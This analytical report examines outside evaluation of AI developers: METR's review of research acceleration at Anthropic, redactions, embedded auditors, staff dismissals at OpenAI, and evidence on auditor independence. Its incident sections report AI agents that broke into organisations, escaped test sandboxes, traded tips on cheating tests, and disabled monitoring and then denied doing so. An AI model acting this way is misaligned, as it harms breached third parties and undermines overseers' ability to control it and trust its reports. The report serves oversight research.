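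In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model also reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This was twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

A 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling of the company's pace. Suppose AI makes half of the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, perhaps because people have to wait for experiments to finish. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 per cent, of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. With a sixfold gain it would go about 1.7 times as fast. Reported productivity could therefore double while the company's pace barely changed. The staff may also misjudge their productivity,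 and METR had warned in May that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

METR's two main conclusions do not show that AI alone has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused just over half of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.45 times as fast as before, and AI would have multiplied that rate by only about 1.3. If AI caused all of the increase, it would have multiplied the rate by 1.9. The interviews pointed towards the upper end of this range, but METR called them difficult to interpret.

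METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop the acceleration within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the likely obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a good reason to give assessors time, because if METR had stopped after its first set of documents, it might have published a view that later documents contradicted.

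METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day. After reading both the public report and a private version, METR wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a remark that thezvi quotes, saying that from her reading of the research report and the policy, it looked as though Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

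### What analysts had concluded from public data

Several people had already tried to measure the acceleration without inside access. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) fitted different curves to the history of four public measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The main cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The study appeared in April and covered the whole industry, so it could not show what had happened inside Anthropic since then.

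Another analysis, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI had sped up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. It was written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

In July, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He tried several models, starting from Anthropic's published figure that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Researchers do more than write code, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. In a simple economic model, research output grows with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times the code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which AI-written code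 may not be, and he noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

Anthropic itself was more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), based on a reading of all 186 pages, notes that Anthropic still called the risk from automated research "low" but with less conviction than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

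Epoch AI measured the progress of models, Kwa measured the output of researchers, and *My picture of the present in AI* measured the speed of engineering, so these estimates can't simply be ranked by accuracy. Still, a careful reader of public sources in August could have guessed that research at Anthropic was going 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it once had. METR's headline figure was within that range.

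Even the 1.9 estimate depended only partly on METR's access. According to thezvi, a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had already given an estimate of about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. With only the released models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores also made that argument much harder to defend.

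Inside access was more useful for finding causes. An outsider would have needed the company's own records to rule out a faster increase in training computation or to look for obstacles. But the public is least able to check METR's work on these subjects.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. Many of METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on what was cut.

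NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. According to a German version of the report's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR conceded that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. This ambiguity makes the cuts more damaging, because when experts disagree about evidence, readers need to know not only the conclusion but also whose interpretation prevailed and why.

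Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

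The second reason is serious because some competitors may take fewer precautions. But a company worried only about its profits would also want to hide what makes its research fast, so both reasons lead to the same cuts. An outsider therefore cannot tell which reason was behind a given cut.

The report's central finding may also have suited Anthropic. METR published the report two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and investors may well like to hear that a developer is making two years of progress in one. Anthropic's willingness to let this finding be published therefore does not show that it would allow one that put customers off.

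### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra had written her essay in September 2026, about six weeks before the report came out. Writing for herself, not METR, she thought people were discussing "verifying" and "auditing" developers before the science could support it. Companies make few claims about loss of control that are precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She therefore wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they could, instead of only announcing whether a company had passed.

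She expected three benefits. Developers would learn about their competitors' safety practices in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the industry, who face the same risks but gain less from rapid development, could help set standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

The third benefit matters most for monitoring quality, because no one can tell from a verdict alone how good the evaluator was. If one evaluator spends three months on a company's records and another spends three days, and both have to show their evidence, the second will clearly have less of it.

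McCandlish's worry applies mainly to her first benefit, because competitors may learn how Anthropic trains its models from the same document that explains how it tests its safeguards. Many kinds of evidence are less risky to publish. Anthropic could publish the wording of a staff survey, the number of replies and the spread of answers without revealing any training method, and METR's criticism in May depended on those details. An analysis of which shortages might slow research is harder to publish safely, because competitors could use it to decide where to spend their money.

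A second team could also read the full report in confidence and state publicly whether it agreed with METR. That would provide some of the third benefit without informing competitors, though readers would have to trust two groups instead of one. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would give the evidence to people whom Anthropic did not choose. Few of them could judge it without expert help, and the report would be more likely to leak if many people saw it.

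Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies will protect their intellectual property, so she does not ask for complete openness. Even so, the acceleration report fell well short of her standard. The October 2025 review came closer, because Anthropic made only small redactions and METR could say which of them mattered. But the 2025 reviewers were studying a model that struggled with tasks longer than tens of minutes. As models become more useful for research, evidence about how developers use them becomes more important to the public and more valuable to competitors, so disputes over redactions will probably get harder to resolve.

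### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began the embedded evaluation it had promised the month before. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for a few forbidden categories. The team can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories.

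In the earlier assessments, METR mostly made requests and Anthropic decided whether to grant them. That works for questions an assessor already has, but not for a change that nobody mentions, such as Boeing's expansion of its MCAS software. Someone who reads internal discussions every day is more likely to notice that a safeguard has changed or that a team has stopped running a test.

Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them when the matter justifies it. Sharing them could be important because many safety arguments, including those in the sabotage reports, depend on reading a model's written reasoning.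 If a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, those arguments would weaken, and evaluators would need to know about the design to understand why.

Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six-person team's work. This restriction protects the company's secrets but makes monitoring harder. If a member of the team notices that a claim in the next risk report is wrong, the METR colleagues who review that report may not find out until the team publishes something.

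The team does not seem to have published any findings by the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Five weeks is a short time to learn how a company of that size works, so the lack of published findings is not evidence of failure. McCandlish stressed that the acceleration study began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so it does not count as the team's first result.

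### What a handful of volunteers can show

METR found an error in Anthropic's treatment of a survey and judged that a public risk report understated how fast research was moving. This one case is enough to show that capable outsiders with inside access can find faults that a developer's own reviewers miss or leave in place.

These assessments don't establish how often outsiders would find a serious fault. Developers volunteered for all of them and strongly influenced what METR could see. A company that knows its files contain evidence of a scandal is less likely to invite outsiders in, so volunteers may have less to hide than companies that refuse. Five of the seven assessments in the table concern Anthropic alone, so the results may reflect the habits of one company and one evaluator.

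There is also no control group of similar reports that no outsider reviewed. Anthropic's own stress-testing team examined the first sabotage report at the same time as METR, so the company might have corrected some of the weak arguments without outside help. Measuring METR's contribution would require such a control group, or at least a record of what Anthropic had planned to change before METR's comments arrived.

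METR repeatedly found that the risk was low, but this finding is open to the same doubts as any clean report. METR's detailed criticism makes leniency less likely, since a reviewer who wanted to please the company would be unlikely to call its evidence inadequate, but METR may still have lacked the evidence to disagree.

Assessors could learn more from such cases if they published how far their findings overlapped with the developer's. Suppose the company's tests find ten faults in a model and an outsider's tests find eight, including four of the company's ten. If the outsider finds the same 40 per cent of all faults, there are about 20 in total, six of which neither side has found. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Both sides tend to find the obvious ones, so the number still unknown is probably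 higher. In March 2026, METR had reason to suspect undetected misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, and overlap figures would have given readers some idea of how much there was.

Developers could also select some of the claims for outside review at random. A company might list 20 claims from its next risk report and draw five by lottery for an outsider to check in depth. The results would then provide some evidence about all 20, which a review of hand-picked claims cannot do. If a second evaluator checked the same five separately, readers could see how often two competent teams disagree, as Morgan did with the bond ratings of banks.

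METR saw no significant obstacle to faster progress at Anthropic during the following 12 months. By late 2027, outsiders should be able to tell whether the acceleration continued and so check this judgement, if Anthropic still shows them the scores of its unreleased models.

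## How the known failures of 2026 came to light

METR began investigating the Hugging Face attack only after the victim and OpenAI had each noticed it. To see how much outside monitors help find such failures, we can ask who discovered each incident first, as Dyck and colleagues did for corporate frauds.

The table covers the better-documented incidents of 2026 in which AI models acted on real systems without permission. It is not complete, since OpenAI alone had listed 19 such incidents on its public page by mid-October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Irregular, which appears in several rows, is an Israeli security company that developers hire to test how well their models can hack.

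| What happened | When | Who noticed first | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during security tests | From April | Anthropic or Irregular | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests | From 24 May | A moderator of the wiki, 2 June | Outside researchers and the press, early September | About 15 weeks |
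| Agents that seem to be OpenAI's acted on other websites | Unclear | Outside researchers | The same researchers, by 9 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents breached Australia's Medicare portal | June | Probably OpenAI | The government learned of it in September | About 3 months |
| An OpenAI model bought something with a stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | OpenAI, mid-October | About 16 weeks |
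| An OpenAI model altered an organisation's internal system and took 147,451 rows of data | June | OpenAI | OpenAI, mid-October | 15 to 20 weeks |
| An OpenAI model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government site | June | OpenAI | OpenAI, mid-October | 15 to 20 weeks |
| An OpenAI agent got online from an isolated test | June | OpenAI | OpenAI, mid-October | 15 to 20 weeks |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
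| An OpenAI model got out of a test run by Irregular | Unclear | OpenAI or Irregular | OpenAI, by early November | Unclear |
| A Meta model did the same | Unclear | Meta or Irregular | Meta, by September | Unclear |
| A Google model did the same | Unclear | Google or Irregular | Google, by early November | Unclear |
| Agents took unauthorised action online in 10 of 122 tests run by the UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | The institute | The institute and OpenAI, by September | Unclear |
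| A security researcher's agent took customer records from the software company WorkOS | 25 October | WorkOS, 30 October | WorkOS, 2 November | 8 days |

The following count comes from adding up the table, not from a published source. It leaves out the WorkOS case, because no AI developer was running the agent involved, and counts Anthropic's three breaches as one incident.

| First to notice | Incidents |
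|---|---|
| The developer | 5 |
| The developer or its test contractor | 4 |
| The victim | 2 |
| A government institute | 1 |
| Volunteer researchers | 1 |
| The press | 0 |
| An independent auditor | 0 |

Auditors discovered none of the incidents counted here, but that is weak evidence about what they can do. Most of the incidents with known dates happened between April and July, when almost no outsiders could read a developer's internal records, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators did not start until October. The count also excludes incidents that nobody has noticed, which are the ones where an auditor would be most useful.

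Ten of the 13 incidents involve models that are, or seem to be, OpenAI's. This may partly reflect how hard OpenAI has searched its own records since July, and a developer that searched less would look better in the table. Adding the other incidents on OpenAI's page would probably further raise the share of incidents discovered by the developer.

Of the five discoveries credited to developers, one is credited by inference. Goyal and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents breached Australian government websites. The government heard about the Medicare portal in the same month that OpenAI was warning affected organisations, so OpenAI probably found the breach itself.

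### Developers found a lot, but late

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, two of which it rated critical. Financiarul adds that OpenAI discovered three of the four only in August or September. In the hospital case, another AI model was grading the work but did not consistently flag what the first model had done.

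OpenAI found these cases because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look. It began searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and by 26 September had warned more than 100 organisations. Arthur Andersen's former clients went through a similar search after the Enron scandal.

OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents going online when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In response to a second alert on 5 July, the company shut down the affected service and repaired it, but the people in charge still did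 not realise what the message board meant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

OpenAI therefore had the information more than six weeks before the attack, but different people held different parts of it. An auditor with access to the company's security records in late June could have read the 27 June alert, but nobody can know whether the auditor would have taken it more seriously than the on-call staff did.

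Developers may find it harder to rely on their own monitoring in future. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. No agent in those cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in its logs. In October, however, OpenAI reported that one agent had switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team, and that another had removed a monitoring tool and then denied doing so (ABC Audio, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). METR's count doesn't include these two incidents because neither is known to have affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI disclosed both within weeks, much faster than the June cases.

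### Victims see the damage but not the cause

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring software and told the public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. Identifying the model required OpenAI's own records. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and the next day it connected that activity to the intrusion.

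WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer records, traced them to an internal sales tool and closed off public access to the tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the company learned that an escaped AI agent had made the queries when the researcher who had been running the agent came forward.

Both companies have security staff, but the German wiki, DseWiki, was largely dormant and depended on a moderator. According to Willison's timeline, the moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Later that month, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a single week. The moderator was the first person known to have noticed the problem, but had no reason to suspect an AI developer.

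Almost three months later, outside researchers worked out what had happened. Members of a group called the Nightingale collective told Reuters that they had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding more sites after the story appeared.

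Volunteers can do this without a developer's permission, so they are hard to silence. But they can find only what agents leave on public pages, and agents that did not name their developer would have been much harder to trace. Each of the three critical or large-scale data thefts in the table might have left no trace on public pages.

### Testers who caused the incidents

Irregular, an outside tester, helped cause some of the failures. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents involving tests that Irregular oversaw. The firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the barriers separating the tests from the internet had not been set up as intended.

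Lahav has given few technical details and has not made clear publicly whether Irregular or its clients noticed the breaches first. He said the company solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened". If he meant the day the developers discovered the breaches, Irregular had missed them too. If he meant the day of the breaches themselves, somebody noticed quickly but the public did not hear for months. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests behind Anthropic's disclosure went back to April.

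The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. OpenAI explained that this let the agents find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. This result is unusually informative because it includes the number of tests as well as the number of failures. Nobody outside the developers can tell whether the other incidents happened once in a hundred runs or once in a million. The 8 per cent figure does not apply to ordinary products, which have their filters switched on.

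### Finding an incident and making it public

OpenAI appears to have known about the wiki long before the public did. After visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, the agents' activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief flurry in early July. The Nightingale researchers inferred that the company had noticed and intervened. If they are right, OpenAI kept quiet for about 11 weeks. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the activity.

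OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised to write its own. It published the first six reports under that standard on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The timing suggests that press coverage sped up disclosure, though journalists were not the first to notice any incident in the table.

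American law did little to make the company disclose quickly. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack did not count because it began inside an evaluation. European rules are broader and require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident, but would not say when.

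### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Reuters story depended partly on employees willing to talk. Employees exposed more of the corporate frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample than any other group, and they could be just as important to an AI auditor, who may not know which records to ask for.

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR.

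Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

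OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company insists that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also claims to have found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but doesn't explain what that was.

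The investigation reportedly began after a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which makes some of the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

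These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak also said that OpenAI accused him of dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", which could describe both a conversation with an evaluator and a breach of the company's rules. The main question is what the researchers shared, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. The timing of the investigation fits OpenAI's concern about a leak, but dismissing the main contact with METR without a written explanation would also fit a wish to reduce contact with evaluators.

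The dismissals could weaken monitoring whichever side is right. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones may avoid evaluators altogether. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In the earlier deterrence example, if fear halved the employee's chance of exposing the shortcut, the total probability of exposure would fall from 0.25 to 0.175, and the shortcut would again be worth taking.

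### What protects an employee who talks to an evaluator

US law does little to protect an employee who speaks to a private evaluator. Most American jobs are "at will", so a company can dismiss someone without giving a reason, unless its real reason is illegal.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the relevant authority. METR is none of these, so an employee could be protected for giving a document to the attorney general but not for giving the same document to METR.

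Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. Anthropic's staff should have this protection now that the company's shares trade publicly. But a dangerous model is not in itself a fraud, and the law does not protect employees who report to an outside safety evaluator.

Employees who talk to evaluators therefore depend mostly on their company's permission. OpenAI's suspicions were about model architecture, which is also off limits to METR's embedded team at Anthropic. An employee who wants to warn an evaluator that a new design hides more of a model's reasoning may not be able to explain the danger without describing the design.

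*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI in October to protect whistleblowers. A promise from OpenAI would help, but the company could later change its policy or dispute whether it covered a particular conversation. Legislators could give employees firmer protection by adding approved evaluators to the list of people they can legally report a danger to. Developers would have good reason to object unless those evaluators were required to keep trade secrets confidential.

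## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls what is published

An AI developer usually decides which outsiders may examine it and on what terms. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had much the same power over the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field experiment, economists and the state's environmental regulator took that power away from a randomly chosen half, approximately, of a group of plants. The experiment is the best available evidence on whether auditors report differently when the company they audit no longer chooses and pays them.

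### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A 1996 court order requires plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential to file an audit every year. In the ordinary system, the plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit in three seasons to sample waste water and chimney gases. The firm sends its report to the plant and the regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for auditing polluting plants that had strict formal rules. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although doing the work properly at a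 typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The 240 plants in the control group kept the ordinary system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

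Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the control plants, so the researchers could see how honest the ordinary audits were. For soot and dust from boilers, the ordinary auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' figures.

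The next table combines the researchers' estimates for all the pollutants they compared.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the colleges' | 35% | 86% |

Auditors therefore revealed about a third of the violations in the ordinary system and most of them in the reformed one. The reform probably raised both the chance of finding a problem and the chance of reporting it, the two parts of DeAngelo's definition, since an auditor who never takes a sample cannot find anything.

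Some firms audited plants under the old and new rules at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. The reform therefore did not work by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at control plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks by a third to a half when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

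The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70 per cent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but rarely when a plant was only slightly over. More honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

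### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the lottery, the central payment, the repeat readings and the bonuses as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The bonuses are a partial exception because they began a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, which suggests that they made auditors more accurate. But every auditor in that group became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could have caused the jump.

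Duflo and colleagues argue that the four parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to look lenient, because plants could choose whom to hire next year. A lottery would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. This reasoning is plausible, but it means the experiment offers little support for adopting only one of the parts, such as central payment.

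The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might in time have started to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on rough assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### When the rated company pays

A natural experiment in the credit-rating business isolates the effect of who pays. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, but S&P went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the same switch.

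While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds all along, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the rise. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

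*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable interpretation. It found that agencies became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors, once issuers paid them. S&P's ratings might have been too harsh before the change, perhaps because issuers share more information with a rater they have hired. Better information could explain the higher ratings for weak bonds, which are hard to judge from outside, but it explains less well why ratings rose with the expected fee. A closer relationship may have made the raters both better informed and more generous, and the same could happen to an AI evaluator that has deep access at a developer's invitation.

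Having someone other than the developer pay the auditor does not guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that raters tend to give ratings that suit the investors who pay them. This bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably tell when a rating was wrong. Donors and governments that pay for AI evaluations also have preferences, and a donor who worries about AI might prefer an alarming report.

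### Who pays for AI evaluations

Anthropic's two best-known outside evaluators work on very different financial terms. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee if a harsh report damaged the relationship. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

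Accenture has other clients, though, and some of them will want to know whether Anthropic's models are safe. DeAngelo's argument about large auditors applies to Accenture, because a firm with many clients has a reputation to protect. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Outsiders cannot yet test which pressure is stronger, because Faculty's work at Anthropic has just begun.

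METR takes no payment for assessing risks, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee. But developers give METR access to their models and an allowance of tokens for running them, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could make METR's other work more expensive, or leave it out of the next assessment.

METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident influenced what they wrote and redacted when they reported on the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted some non-public information and commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure,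 emphasis, clarity and tone. According to Reuters, they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

The investigators also had to be careful for the public's sake, because a report that scared every developer away from outside investigation might leave the public knowing less in the long run. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them.

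Assessors' personal finances can also create conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may still own shares in them, often because they cannot sell for some time. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. A rule that covers only payments to the evaluation organisation would miss both problems.

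### Small evaluators and rich developers

Evaluators have far less money than the companies they study. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a research charity, and it makes METR less dependent on any one developer's goodwill. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, which is more than METR raised in those six months.

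The gap in staff is harder to measure. According to *The AI Doc*, a documentary cited by Tom's Guide, more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on its safety. The second figure looks too low, because Brundage and colleagues estimated that outside evaluation alone probably employs a few hundred people, and developers also have safety researchers. Even so, a large developer can easily assign more people to answer an evaluator's questions than the evaluator has working on the evaluation.

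An evaluator can work with a much smaller budget than the developer's, since checking a claim usually costs much less than building a model. The difference in budgets is a bigger problem for the evaluator's independence. A small organisation may be unable to afford a long legal dispute over a redaction, or to buy the model access it now gets for free. A developer may also hire away the staff who know that developer best.

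### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised assessors "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the companies' private talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

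In September, a group of evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The conditions include evaluators' control over their own findings, broad access to developers, and protection from retaliation. An embedded evaluator should also have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to fall short of that last condition, while METR's appears to meet it.

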